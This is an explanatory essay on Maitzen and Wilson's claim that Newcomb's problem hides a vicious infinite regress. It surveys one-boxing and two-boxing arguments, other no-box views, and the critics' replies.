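# Maitzen and Wilson's argument that Newcomb's problem is ill-formed

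## What is Newcomb's problem, and why do some philosophers reject both answers?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. A player may take one box or two, after a highly reliable Predictor has forecast the choice and used the forecast to decide whether to fill one of the boxes. The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in the early 1960s, and the philosopher Robert Nozick popularized it in a 1969 essay. Most philosophers who have written about it since defend one choice or the other. A minority reject both because they think the problem itself is flawed. In *Newcomb's Hidden Regress* (2003), Stephen Maitzen and Garnett Wilson make the most sweeping argument for this view. They claim that nobody can describe the player's circumstances in finitely many words, so nobody can understand or solve the problem.

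### The boxes and the payoffs

In Newcomb's problem, a player faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take only the opaque box or take both, options that philosophers call one-boxing and two-boxing. Some time before the choice, the Predictor studied the player and forecast which option the player would take. The Predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The player knows these rules, knows that the Predictor is almost always right, and wants as much money as possible. The contents of both boxes are already fixed when the player chooses.

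| | The Predictor forecast one-boxing | The Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Player takes only the opaque box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Player takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for two-boxing is that it pays $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever the opaque box contains. If the million is there, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If the opaque box is empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Decision theorists say that an act dominates another when it does better in every possible state of the world, and choosing a dominant act seems hard to fault. A well-meaning friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both boxes whatever it contained.

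The case for one-boxing comes from expected value, the average of an act's payoffs with each payoff weighted by its probability. Let *r* be the Predictor's reliability, meaning the probability that the forecast matches the choice, whichever choice the player makes. Then:

- One-boxing: *r* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *r*) × $0 = $1,000,000*r*
- Two-boxing: *r* × $1,000 + (1 − *r*) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − $1,000,000*r*

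If the Predictor is 99% reliable, one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. At 90%, the figure Schmidtz and Wright (2008) use in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, the values are $900,000 and $101,000. The two acts have equal expected value when 2,000,000*r* = 1,001,000, where *r* is the Predictor's reliability, so *r* = 0.5005. The Predictor therefore needs to be only slightly more reliable than a coin toss for one-boxing to have the higher expected value, because the million is so much larger than the thousand.

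In *Decision*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey stated the same threshold as a difference between two probabilities, the probability that the million is there given one-boxing and the probability that it is there given two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher expected value when the difference exceeds 0.001.

### Two theories of rational choice

Both arguments look sound, but they recommend opposite acts, so one of them must contain a mistake if the problem is well-formed.

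Dominance reasoning can fail. A student might reason that, pass or fail, an evening off is more pleasant than an evening of study, and conclude that studying is pointless. This reasoning fails because studying changes the chance of passing. Dominance reasoning is reliable only when the player's act does not change the probabilities of the states.

Whether two-boxing dominates also depends on how one divides up the states. Schmidtz and Wright redraw the table with one column for "the Predictor is correct" and another for "the Predictor is mistaken". One-boxing now pays $1,000,000 in the first column and nothing in the second; two-boxing pays $1,000 in the first and $1,001,000 in the second. The boxes and the money are the same, but neither act dominates. A player who thinks the first column is 90% likely will want to take one box. Anyone who prefers the original table therefore needs a reason,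 and the two main theories of rational choice disagree about what that reason could be.

Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good the outcome is expected to be, given that the act is done. It weights each payoff by the probability of the state conditional on the act, as in the sums above, so its followers take one box. They treat the player's choice as evidence about what the Predictor did, and as very strong evidence if the Predictor is very reliable.

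Causal decision theory ranks acts by their expected effects. The contents of the opaque box are already settled, so the causal theorist uses the same probability, *x*, that it contains the million for both acts. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000*x* and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000*x* + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *x* is. This is the dominance argument again, but now there is a reason to use the original columns, because they represent states of the world that the player can't influence.

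Nozick supported the causal side with a case that Schmidtz and Wright retell. Joe knows that his father is either Stu or Tom. Stu died of an inheritable disease genetically linked to academic leanings, and Tom did not. Joe prefers an academic career to one in athletics, but he reasons that choosing athletics would make Tom the likelier father and lower his own risk of the disease. Nozick thought it would be wild to pick a career for that reason. Joe's choice might be a sign of who his father is, but it can't change who his father is. Two-boxers think a player who forgoes the $1,000 makes the same mistake Joe would make by choosing athletics to lower his risk.

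One-boxers can reply that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars and people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Schmidtz and Wright find this reply appealing. They would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no causal effect on what is in the opaque box, but they would take one if all they knew was that one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers about $100,000. Their answer depends on how sure the player is of the causal story, and the usual description of the problem gives little information about that, since it hardly explains how the Predictor manages to be right.

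Two-boxers also disagree about why they are right. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells use counterexamples to argue that the causal dominance principle behind the standard argument for two-boxing is false. They still take both boxes, based on a different principle that links rational choice to guidance and to maximizing actual value.

### The no-box view

After decades of debate, some philosophers have come to suspect that Newcomb's problem has no right answer because something is wrong with the problem itself. This is called the no-box view. Maitzen and Wilson sort its defenders into two camps. Some think the solution is *underdetermined* because the description specifies too little for any answer to follow, like a chess puzzle that omits whose move it is. Others think it is *overdetermined*, meaning that the description specifies too much and supports incompatible answers.

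In *Newcomb's many problems* (1978), which first appeared in 1975, Isaac Levi objected that the claim that the Predictor is right 90% of the time is ambiguous. As Schmidtz and Wright report his point, a natural reading is that 90% of the people whom the Predictor expects to one-box do so. The expected-value argument instead requires that 90% of the people who one-box are people whom the Predictor expected to one-box. Levi proved that the first does not entail the second.

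The Predictor can be right 90% of the time even if one-boxers win less on average than two-boxers. Suppose that a million people play, that the Predictor forecasts one-boxing for only 100 of them, and that 90% of the forecasts of each kind are correct. Then 90 of those 100 take one box and find the million. Of the other 999,900 players, a tenth, or 99,990, also take one box, but find it empty. One-boxers therefore average about $899, while two-boxers average about $1,011, because ten of them also find the million. Even a player who goes purely by the averages should then take both boxes.

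The loose description covers several problems with different answers, but this kind of underdetermination is easy to repair. Schmidtz and Wright state that they mean the probability of the forecast given the choice, and anyone who wants to restore the classic puzzle can do the same.

J. L. Mackie raised a deeper objection in 1977, arguing, in Maitzen and Wilson's summary, that any conceivable explanation of the Predictor's reliability makes the structure of the problem incoherent. He concluded, in a line quoted by the blog essay *against newcomb* (2025), that the situation "is of a kind that simply cannot occur". The break-even figure makes this harder to accept, because his argument must also cover Predictors who do only a little better than chance. A 99% reliable Predictor may be science fiction, but many people could forecast their friends' choices a little better than chance, and that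 is enough to make the two rules conflict.

Graham Priest instead accepted both arguments in *Rational Dilemmas* (2002). He held that the choice is overdetermined, because the player rationally ought to take one box and also rationally ought to take both, which nobody can do. Later writers have listed Priest among the no-boxers, but the label fits him loosely, since he found no flaw in the description of the problem. He took the problem to show that a person can be rationally required to do incompatible things.

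Jeffrey is the most striking convert, because his 1965 book, *The Logic of Decision*, had supplied the formula that one-boxers use. For years he treated Newcomb's problem as a real decision problem and accepted two-boxing as the solution. But in his last book, *Subjective Probability* (2004), he concluded that Newcomb problems are not decision problems at all. He compared them to M. C. Escher's picture of a staircase that climbs back to its own starting point, where each step makes sense but the whole staircase doesn't. In a review of the book, Fitelson (2005) remarked that its final section renounces much of what Jeffrey had long said on the subject.

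*Decision*, an earlier version of the same chapter, contains a precise reason for the suspicion. Let *A* be the player's taking both boxes and *B* the opaque box's being empty. Storytellers usually present the choice as a strong sign of the forecast and the forecast as a strong sign of the choice. That gives the player the probability of *B* given *A* (call it *p*), of *B* given not-*A* (*p′*), and of *A* given *B* (*q*). But these numbers already fix the odds that the player will take both boxes:

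P(*A*) / P(not-*A*) = *q* *p′* / ((1 − *q*) *p*)

If *p* is 0.99, *p′* is 0.01 and *q* is 0.99, the odds are exactly one to one, so the player must think two-boxing 50% likely for as long as those numbers hold. But deliberation is supposed to push the probability of some act towards certainty, so a player who makes up their mind has to give up one of the numbers. Jeffrey noted that in an ordinary decision problem, *p* and *p′* stay fixed while *q* changes as the player deliberates, and nobody bothers to mention *q*.

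Jeffrey's charge is that the player has too much information to have anything left to decide. Priest's is that two valid arguments reach conflicting conclusions, though both charges roughly treat the problem as overdetermined. A defender of the problem can answer Jeffrey's charge by withholding *q*, since the expected-value argument never uses it. That does not answer his further worry that, if some hidden state of the player influences both the choice and the forecast, *p* and *p′* will shift as the player learns which choice that state favors. He said that a smoker in a similar predicament, who believes that a single gene causes both smoking and cancer, is less making up their mind than finding out how it is already made up.

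Maitzen and Wilson put themselves in the underdetermined camp, but they think their predecessors there conceded too much. On Levi's view, the problem lacks a detail that somebody could add. Maitzen and Wilson argue that it cannot be set up at all, because the attempt to say what the player believes leads to an infinite regress. Don Hubin and Glenn Ross had argued in 1985 that a perfect Predictor makes special trouble, but Maitzen and Wilson's objection does not depend on infallibility. They mean it to hold for any degree of reliability, any method of prediction and any sums of money.

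### When is an infinite regress a fault?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* defines an infinite regress as a series with a first member and no last, in which each member leads to or generates the next. A regress is vicious if it defeats the theory or description that produces it, and benign otherwise. Finding a regress therefore doesn't always refute a theory, though philosophers often treat it as a refutation.

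The natural numbers form a benign regress. Under the standard axioms of arithmetic, zero is a number, every number has a successor, zero is not the successor of any number, and no two numbers have the same successor. Zero's successor must therefore be a new number, one. One's successor can't be zero or one, so it must also be new, and so on forever. Hardly anyone objects to this, because nobody had reason to think the numbers would run out.

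The same pattern can cause problems elsewhere. Suppose that every event is caused by an earlier one, and that no event comes before itself, even by way of other events. This also produces an endless series, but there is evidence against this one. Physics gives good reason to think that past time is finite, and some reason to think that a finite stretch of time cannot contain endlessly many changes. The series of events has the same structure as the series of numbers, so the difference comes from what we know about events and numbers.

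A harder case, which goes back to the philosopher F. H. Bradley, concerns predication, the act of saying that a thing has a property. One answer to what it is for a rose to be red is that the rose is bound to the property of redness. But "the rose is bound to redness" is also a predication, this time about two things and a relation between them. If the first predication needed an account, so does the second, and that account will introduce a further relation, so each answer leaves another predication to explain.

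Whether the regress is vicious depends on what the questioner wanted. If someone finds "the rose is red" unintelligible and asks for an analysis of it, the regress is vicious, because every answer in the series uses the very thing that person doesn't understand. But someone else may understand the sentence and only want to know what feature of the world makes it true. For that person the regress is harmless, because a single state of affairs, the rose's being red, can make all of the endlessly many sentences in the series true.

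Maitzen and Wilson's objection to Newcomb's problem concerns whether a player can understand it. They call their regress vicious because, in their view, a player who asks which circumstances the Predictor's forecast was about, like Bradley's first questioner, gets a description that contains the phrase that needs explaining.

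## How do Maitzen and Wilson derive an infinite regress?

Maitzen and Wilson derive the regress from the phrase "how many boxes you will take". They arrive at this phrase by trying to write down the circumstances of a player in Newcomb's problem, in three attempts labelled C1, C2 and C3. They argue that C1 and C3 describe much easier problems, and that nobody could finish writing out C2.

### Three attempts at a description

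All three attempts describe what the player believes as well as what is on the table. Suppose the transparent box will explode when anyone touches it. A player would be better off leaving it alone, but a player who is unaware of the danger is not irrational to reach for it. Newcomb's problem is about rationality in this sense, which depends on the player's information, so a complete description of the problem has to include the player's beliefs.

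In C1, the player faces the two boxes but has no belief about whether the contents of the opaque box depend on a forecast. This player should take both, because $1,000 is in plain view and there is no reason to leave it behind. Even committed two-boxers don't think their answer to Newcomb's problem is that obvious, so C1 must be a different problem.

C2 adds the missing belief. The player now believes that the Predictor has made a prediction of how many boxes the player will take. Maitzen and Wilson immediately ask, "take in which circumstances?" The forecast can't be about what the player would do in C1, where the answer is trivial. It must be about what the player will do in Newcomb's problem, where the player believes that the Predictor has forecast how many boxes the player will take. But that answer ends with the phrase that prompted the question, so the question comes up again. The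 first three rounds look like this:

1. The player believes that the Predictor has forecast how many boxes the player will take.
2. The player believes that the Predictor has forecast how many boxes the player will take when the player believes that the Predictor has forecast how many boxes the player will take.
3. The player believes that the Predictor has forecast how many boxes the player will take when the player believes that the Predictor has forecast how many boxes the player will take when the player believes that the Predictor has forecast how many boxes the player will take.

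Replying "in those very circumstances" doesn't help, in their view, because the question was what those circumstances are.

C3 is the only way Maitzen and Wilson see to stop the regress. If two were obviously the rational number of boxes, they say, "two boxes" could replace "how many boxes you will take", and the player would believe that the Predictor had forecast two-boxing. The description would then be finite. But a player who believes it will infer that the opaque box is empty and that only the transparent box can contain money. Anyone who draws that inference and wants money will take the transparent box. C3 therefore has a trivial answer too, and it isn't Newcomb's problem either.

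### The dilemma and its premises

Maitzen and Wilson turn this into a dilemma. Either "how many boxes you will take" trivially means "two boxes", or it is short for a longer phrase that ends with those same words. If it means "two boxes", C2 is just C3, and the problem is too easy to deserve attention. If it is short for the longer phrase, the same dilemma arises for the words at the end of that phrase, and so on forever. They assume that two-boxing is not trivially correct, so they conclude that the full description is infinitely long and that nobody can understand it.

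The argument needs at least six premises:

- What a player should rationally do depends on what the player believes, so a description of the problem must include those beliefs.
- "How many boxes you will take" is incomplete until someone specifies the circumstances of the taking.
- Pointing back to the circumstances, with a word such as "those", does not specify them.
- The player wants money and draws obvious inferences.
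- Two-boxing is not trivially correct, even if it is correct.
- Nobody can understand a description that would take infinitely many words to write out.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about pointing back, which largely determines whether the regress is vicious. But the step from C2 to C3 has a separate fault.

Suppose the Predictor is right only half the time, whichever choice players make. One-boxing then has an expected value of $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000, so evidential and causal decision theory both recommend taking both boxes. The answer to "how many boxes?" is now trivially "two". On Maitzen and Wilson's reasoning, this player should believe that the Predictor forecast two-boxing. But the player doesn't believe this, because a Predictor with that record is just as likely to have forecast one-boxing. The phrase "a prediction of how many boxes you will take" refers to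 the question the Predictor tried to answer, and people can get easy questions wrong. Maitzen and Wilson allow for this elsewhere when they write that the Predictor "has made a prediction", because "has predicted" can suggest that the forecast must come true.

Maitzen and Wilson could reply that the phrase needs expanding even when the Predictor is right only half the time. But then the regress has nothing to do with Newcomb's problem being hard, and it would also apply to every situation in which people know that someone has tried to forecast what they will do.

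### Why the details of the story make no difference

The regress starts from the statement that the Predictor has forecast the player's own choice. The player has to believe this whether the Predictor is right 60% of the time or always, whether the opaque box might hold a million dollars or a hundred thousand, and whether the Predictor works from a brain scan, a psychological profile or a crystal ball.

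Making the Predictor slightly fallible can answer Hubin and Ross's complaint, but no such change removes the forecast. Maitzen and Wilson limit their claim to "every genuine version" of the problem. This excludes the version in which the Predictor is right half the time, since nobody is torn about what to do in that case.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Maitzen and Wilson find a similar regress in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose once, separately, whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs Gaifman uses in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (1999), both players get 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 11 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting gives a player 1 more whatever the other does, but two defectors do much worse than two cooperators. David Lewis argued in 1979 that this game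 is a Newcomb problem, so Maitzen and Wilson aren't surprised that it has the same fault.

Their argument has three propositions:

- **P:** Player A's payoff depends on whether player B cooperates.
- **Q:** A player cooperates only if she believes that her opponent will cooperate.
- **R:** Player A's payoff depends on whether B believes that A believes that B believes, and so on without end.

Maitzen and Wilson assume that rational players believe whatever follows from their beliefs. They say that, given this assumption, P and Q entail R, which is infinitely complex and impossible for anyone to understand.

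However, R does not follow from Q. With Gaifman's payoffs, a player who is sure that her opponent will cooperate gets 11 by defecting and 10 by cooperating, so this belief gives her no reason to cooperate. Maitzen and Wilson acknowledge the common view that no rational player cooperates in the one-shot game, but point out that Q is still true on that view, because any statement of the form "she cooperates only if..." is true by default of someone who never cooperates. But if B defects whatever she believes, A's payoff does not depend on what B believes.

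Maitzen and Wilson exempt the iterated game, in which the same two players meet for many rounds, because Q is false there. A player can follow Tit-for-Tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous move, without believing that the opponent will ever cooperate. Repeating Newcomb's problem does not avoid the regress, they say, because the prediction is part of the set-up.

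Other writers have also found circularity in the one-shot game, but they locate it in the players' reasoning. The online essay *Timeless Decision Theory* describes a regress in which each agent cooperates only if it predicts that the other will cooperate, and the other's cooperation depends in turn on a prediction about the first agent. Its solution for this game is to expect a similar opponent to reach the same conclusion, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better. Gaifman had rejected an argument of this form by Douglas Hofstadter because the player's reason for cooperating includes a premise about the player's own choice. He noted that another round of the same reasoning recommends defection, because an opponent who has reasoned this way will cooperate, and defecting against a cooperator yields 11. Gaifman excludes such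 reasons from deliberation without changing the game.

### Objection A: probabilities without a prediction

Maitzen and Wilson answer three objections. Objection A is that Newcomb's problem doesn't need a prediction. The player only has to believe that the opaque box very probably holds the million given one-boxing, that it is very probably empty given two-boxing, and that the choice has no effect on the contents. A common cause, such as the gene in Jeffrey's smoking example, could produce the same conflict.

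Maitzen and Wilson reply that this is a strange set of beliefs and that a player needs a reason to hold it. The story of the Predictor is meant to supply that reason. They add that the gene story can also produce a regress. Terence Horgan, a staunch one-boxer, thought quitting smoking would be rational in that story only if the gene gave smokers a tendency to continue "when confronted with the present decision problem". Maitzen and Wilson ask which problem that is, and the answer includes another reference to the present decision problem.

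Their other reply is about the probabilities themselves. The usual definition of conditional probability is

P(*X* | *Y*) = P(*X* and *Y*) / P(*Y*), provided that P(*Y*) is greater than zero.

Maitzen and Wilson argue that a rational player who does not accept the stated probabilities has no reason to take one box, and therefore has zero probability of doing so. But if that probability is zero, the probabilities conditional on one-boxing are undefined, and the player can't accept them. To accept them, the player must already give one-boxing some chance, which a rational player will do only after accepting them, "and so on".

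A simple example tests this reply. Suppose the player assigns these four probabilities:

| | The opaque box holds the million | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| **The player takes only the opaque box** | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| **The player takes both boxes** | 0.005 | 0.495 |

The four numbers add up to 1, and each row adds up to 0.5. The probability of the million given one-boxing is 0.495 / 0.5, or 99%, and so is the probability of an empty box given two-boxing. The four numbers are enough to calculate every conditional probability that objection A requires. Maitzen and Wilson could still ask in which circumstances the player takes one box or both, but that is their original question, not a new regress about probability.

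The player also doesn't have to be evenly split between the options. Gaifman notes that one can redistribute probability among the acts without changing the probabilities conditional on them, as long as every act keeps some probability. If the player thinks one-boxing is only 10% likely, the four numbers become 0.099, 0.001, 0.009 and 0.891, and the Predictor is still 99% reliable.

The mutual dependence that Maitzen and Wilson describe looks more like a loop than a regress. They claim that a player who accepts the probabilities must give one-boxing a positive chance, and that a rational player who gives one-boxing a positive chance must accept the probabilities. If both claims are true, a rational player does both or neither, and either is consistent. An infinite regress needs something new at every step, but here the player only returns to the same two conditions.

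Maitzen and Wilson compare Newcomb's problem to the Liar ("This sentence is false"), which can't consistently be either true or false. The loop is closer to what Gaifman calls the Truth Teller, a sentence that asserts its own truth and can consistently be either. Gaifman thinks the Truth Teller is as faulty as the Liar, because trying to work out whether it is true always leads back to the same question. That would be a problem for a player with no other evidence, but the Predictor's record with other players is evidence for the probabilities, whatever probability this player assigns to one-boxing. Newcomb's problem also stipulates that the player believes the Predictor is reliable, so it is already clear which of the two states the player is in.

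Both halves of the loop are also open to doubt. Hájek argues in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* that rational people need not be certain that they will choose rationally, and game theorists routinely allow for a "trembling hand", the possibility that a player chooses an action by mistake. A player could therefore give one-boxing a tiny positive chance without seeing anything in its favor.

The other half depends on treating the formula as a definition. This is the usual practice, as Easwaran notes in *Conditional Probabilities*, but some philosophers take conditional probability as basic instead. Hájek argued in 2003 that a conditional probability can be well defined even when its condition has probability zero. Otherwise the reply would also rule out conditional probabilities that make sense. No rational person is going to drink bleach, but the probability of being harmed by it, given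 that one drinks it, is still high.

### Levi on predicting one's own choice

Isaac Levi, who had complained that the Predictor's reliability was ambiguous, would reject the table for a different reason. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), he holds that people deciding what to do should not assign probabilities to their own options. Suppose someone prefers option *a* to option *b*, and a bookmaker offers a bet that pays $10 if they choose *a*. They can guarantee a win by choosing *a*, so they should be willing to pay up to $10 for the bet. If betting odds measure probability, they must be certain that they will choose *a*. But then *b* is no longer a serious possibility for them, and a theory of rational choice has no options left to rule out.

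Levi also concludes that Newcomb cases are "not proper decision problems", but his argument involves no regress. As he sets up the cases, the story gives the probability of the choice given the forecast, while an expected-value calculation needs the probability of the forecast given the choice. Getting from one to the other requires probabilities for the forecasts, and these imply probabilities for the player's options. Maitzen and Wilson can't use this argument to defend their reply to objection A, because Levi accepts theories that start from the probabilities of outcomes given each option, with no probabilities for the options themselves.

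Hájek answers the betting argument with the case of a man who is almost sure that he will fall asleep tonight until someone offers him a million dollars to do so. The offer keeps him awake, so his willingness to bet is a poor measure of what he believed beforehand. Part of the disagreement may be verbal, since Liu and Price (2019) argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that some philosophers call an intention what others call a belief about one's own choice. They also quote Frank Ramsey's 1929 remark that one can evidently have a degree of belief in *q* given *p* without a definite degree of belief in *p*.

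Rabinowicz opposes Levi in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, but he shows that their dispute matters little here. He suggests that an agent may have probabilities for outcomes given acts without having probabilities for the acts themselves, provided that some complete and consistent assignment could fill the gaps. The table above is such an assignment. A player who follows Levi can refuse to adopt it and still use it to prove that the conditional probabilities are consistent.

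### Objections B and C: circular rationality and divine foreknowledge

An anonymous referee raised Objection B. The referee suggested that in game theory, player A is rational if A picks the strategy with the best expected payoff assuming that player B is rational, and B's rationality is defined the same way in terms of A's. Every game would then contain a circle like the one in Newcomb's problem. Maitzen and Wilson reply that nobody could learn what "rational" means from such a definition, so the example supports their case.

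This conclusion is hasty. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each of which is a best reply to the other, and one can check whether a pair qualifies without first defining "rational". Some logicians also deny that circular definitions are empty. In *Finite Circular Definitions*, Gupta holds that such a definition gets its content from a process of revision, which for some definitions is complete after finitely many stages. He credits André Chapuis with using such definitions to build theories of rational choice for certain games.

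Objection C is that people understand the idea of a God who foreknows their actions, even though that idea leads to the same regress. Anyone who believes in such a God must think that God foreknows what they will do given their belief in God's foreknowledge of what they will do, and so on. Maitzen and Wilson answer that they don't claim to understand omniscient foreknowledge, and that several philosophers have argued that omniscience is incoherent. They say that showing Newcomb's problem is no worse off than such a controversial concept hardly rescues it.

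A more ordinary example would have been harder to dismiss. A regular at a café may know that the barista guesses what they will order and starts making their usual coffee as soon as they walk in. The barista is guessing what a customer who knows about the guess will order, and neither of them finds this hard to understand.

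## Is the regress vicious, and what have critics replied?

The café example suggests that the regress is benign, but it doesn't show where Maitzen and Wilson's argument goes wrong. Philosophers have published only a few replies, and these mostly diagnose Newcomb's problem as a whole. The objections to individual steps come first here and are independent of those replies.

### "How many boxes" and "two boxes"

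In their dilemma, Maitzen and Wilson overlook a third reading of "how many boxes you will take", which leaves the number open. A student can believe that the examiner has decided her essay's grade without believing that it is a B or any other particular grade. Likewise, a player can believe that the Predictor forecast some number of boxes without believing that the number was two.

C3 requires the belief that the Predictor forecast two-boxing, which isn't part of Newcomb's problem. A committed two-boxer who trusts the Predictor will end up almost sure that it did, but only after solving the problem and then working out what the Predictor probably expected. Being able to draw that conclusion after solving the problem doesn't make the problem trivial.

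One can even write the player's belief without the troublesome phrase: "Either the Predictor forecast that I would take one box and put the million in the opaque box, or the Predictor forecast that I would take both and left it empty." The sentence is finite, and the player doesn't know which half is true. Maitzen and Wilson could still ask, "take both in which circumstances?" So the distinction refutes C3 but doesn't answer their demand to specify the circumstances.

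### Picking out a choice without describing it

Suppose a pollster predicts who will win next Tuesday's election. The voters know that pollsters are forecasting the result, and some vote differently because of it. A full description of the circumstances in which people vote would therefore have to mention the forecasts. But the date and the country still identify which election the pollster means.

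The phrase "the choice you make here today" works the same way in Newcomb's problem. It makes sense to ask "in which circumstances?" about a conditional forecast, such as what someone would do if offered a job abroad, because that forecast is incomplete until somebody says what the offer is. But the Predictor forecasts one actual choice, which has its circumstances whether or not anyone lists them. The Predictor may need to know many of them to forecast well, but the player only needs to believe that the Predictor is reliable.

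The best answer open to Maitzen and Wilson is that the player has to make the choice rationally, which takes more than identifying it. If a page in a textbook contained only the words "Solve the problem on this page", a student could find the right page and still have nothing to solve. Maitzen and Wilson reject the reply "Those circumstances!" because they think it leaves the player in the same position as the student.

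But the player knows much more than the student does. The player knows the sums of money, the rule for filling the opaque box, the order of events and the Predictor's record. These facts are enough to draw up the payoff table and calculate the expected values. Maitzen and Wilson don't name any fact that only the infinite description could provide and that would change what either decision theory recommends. Each new round of the regress just adds that the player believes the Predictor has made a forecast.

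### Finite descriptions with infinite consequences

A self-referential definition can express the set-up in one sentence. Let *S* be a situation in which a player faces the two boxes, believes that they are in *S*, and believes that the Predictor has forecast how many boxes they will take in *S*. Repeatedly replacing "*S*" with its definition produces an endless description much like Maitzen and Wilson's, but one can use the definition without doing this.

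Game theorists rely on something similar when they talk about common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. One can also say this in finitely many words by saying that each of them knows the fact and knows that it is common knowledge between them.

Maitzen and Wilson point out in a footnote on common knowledge that players in the Prisoner's Dilemma often have to know all the conditions of the game, including the condition that they know all the conditions, and that this also produces a regress. But it is unclear to them that this regress makes every version of the game incomprehensible. This concession is important because the condition mentions itself, just as the description of Newcomb's problem does.

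In another footnote, they contrast R, their endless proposition about the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a finite one, R\*: "Each player's payoff depends on whether she believes that the other player will cooperate". They say that R\* is not equivalent to R, but that it implies R given the game's other conditions. If a finite proposition can imply an infinite one, then having an infinite consequence doesn't make a proposition unintelligible, just as people can understand the few axioms that generate the natural numbers.

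They could reply that a sentence's consequences are different from its meaning, and that having infinitely many consequences does no harm if one already understands the sentence. But Maitzen and Wilson call C2 "elliptical", so on their view the shorter phrase means what the longer one does, and a reader who can't finish the longer phrase hasn't understood the shorter one. Common knowledge of an ordinary fact is easier, because one can understand the fact first and then add the layers of knowledge. They could say that Newcomb's problem has no such fact to start from.

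But the Predictor forecasts whether the player will pick up one box or two, and anyone can understand picking up a box without first thinking about forecasts. One can then add that somebody has forecast the player's choice and that the player knows this. The circularity enters only with the player's beliefs, as it does in common knowledge. The regress is vicious only if one must replace every mention of the choice with a full description of its circumstances, and Maitzen and Wilson give no independent reason to accept that requirement.

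### What people do with the problem

Maitzen and Wilson expect readers to be incredulous. They grant that Newcomb's problem looks comprehensible, but they say the Liar sentence does too, and although all its words make sense, the whole sentence arguably expresses nothing. Feeling that one understands the problem is therefore weak evidence that it makes sense, and how people respond to it is better evidence.

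The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky included Newcomb's problem in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). To make it clear that the player's choice could not change the earlier forecast, they replaced the mysterious Predictor with a fictitious computer program that forecast choices from an existing database. According to *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, a later study of the same question, 14 of their 40 participants (35%) took both boxes and 26 (65%) took one. Shafir and Tversky attributed the one-boxing to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence something without believing that they can.

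It doesn't matter that the program was fictitious, as long as the participants accepted the story. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post on a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, makes the general point that people face Newcomb's problem if they believe someone has predicted their choice.

Earlier surveys had found even more one-boxers. In 1974, 652 readers of *Scientific American* sent in their answers after the columnist Martin Gardner discussed the problem, and 483 (74%) chose one box. In a 1979 experiment by MacCrimmon and Larson, 17 of 19 participants chose one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two new studies, the first with a majority of one-boxers and the second with a majority of two-boxers. It attributes the difference to the second study doing more to rule out backward causation, the idea that a choice could affect an earlier forecast.

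These figures don't prove that the participants understood, since anyone can pick a box without understanding the problem. The samples also differed, and Gardner's readers had just read arguments for both sides. But the researchers were worried about ordinary confusion over cause and effect, which seems to have lessened when they told the story more carefully.

Maitzen and Wilson could say that the participants had understood some simpler problem. But that problem can't have been C1 or C3, because taking both boxes is trivially right in those cases and most of Shafir and Tversky's participants took only one.

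### Is Newcomb's problem a version of the Liar?

The philosopher Peter Slezak also rejects both answers to Newcomb's problem but thinks people can understand the problem. In *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, Slezak (2005) credits Maitzen and Wilson with an important insight and describes their regress as a symptom of a familiar circularity that is "perfectly intelligible". He thinks they also misread the Liar. On his view, the Liar is paradoxical because people understand it and can therefore see that it seems both true and false, whereas a meaningless sentence would produce no contradiction.

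Gaifman takes a position between the two. He holds that the Liar is not gibberish, but that it has no truth-conditions, so nothing could make it true or false. Whoever is right about the Liar, the comparison only helps if Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Slezak tries to show that it does with two statements, in which the demon is the Predictor:

- (a\*) I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts.
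- (b\*) The demon predicts whatever I choose.

Together they yield "I choose the opposite of whatever I choose", which is contradictory in the same way as the Liar.

The idea came from a simpler game in Slezak (1998), in *Rational Decision Theory*. The Predictor puts a million dollars in whichever of two boxes, X and Y, it expects the player *not* to choose. A player who leans towards X will think the money is in Y and switch to Y. But the Predictor will have foreseen this, so the player switches back, and so on. Slezak says that Newcomb's original problem has essentially the same form.

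The payoffs contradict (a\*) when the Predictor has forecast two-boxing. In the X and Y game, the player always does best by choosing the opposite of the forecast. In Newcomb's problem, that is true only if the Predictor forecast one-boxing. If the Predictor forecast two-boxing, the player still does best by taking both boxes, as predicted.

The expected values also differ. If the Predictor is 95% reliable, choosing X and choosing Y are each worth $50,000, so the player has no reason to settle on either. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is worth $950,000 and two-boxing $51,000. Evidential decision theorists who settle on one box have no reason under their own theory to switch, and neither do causal decision theorists who settle on two. Only a player who keeps changing theories will keep changing their choice.

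A recent blog argument has the same weakness. In *Newcomb's problem is incoherent*, thiagovscoelho (2026) claims that if players know that the Predictor is accurate, which choice they think best, and that they will make that choice, they must also know the forecast. A player who settles on one-boxing could infer that the million is in the box, and then two-boxing would look better.

But a player who expects to two-box will infer that the opaque box is empty, and two-boxing will still look best. thiagovscoelho grants this, so the only remaining objection is that the player now knows the forecast, which is true only if the Predictor is perfect. If the Predictor is 99% reliable, the player can be confident about the forecast without knowing it, and the standard problem requires no more than that.
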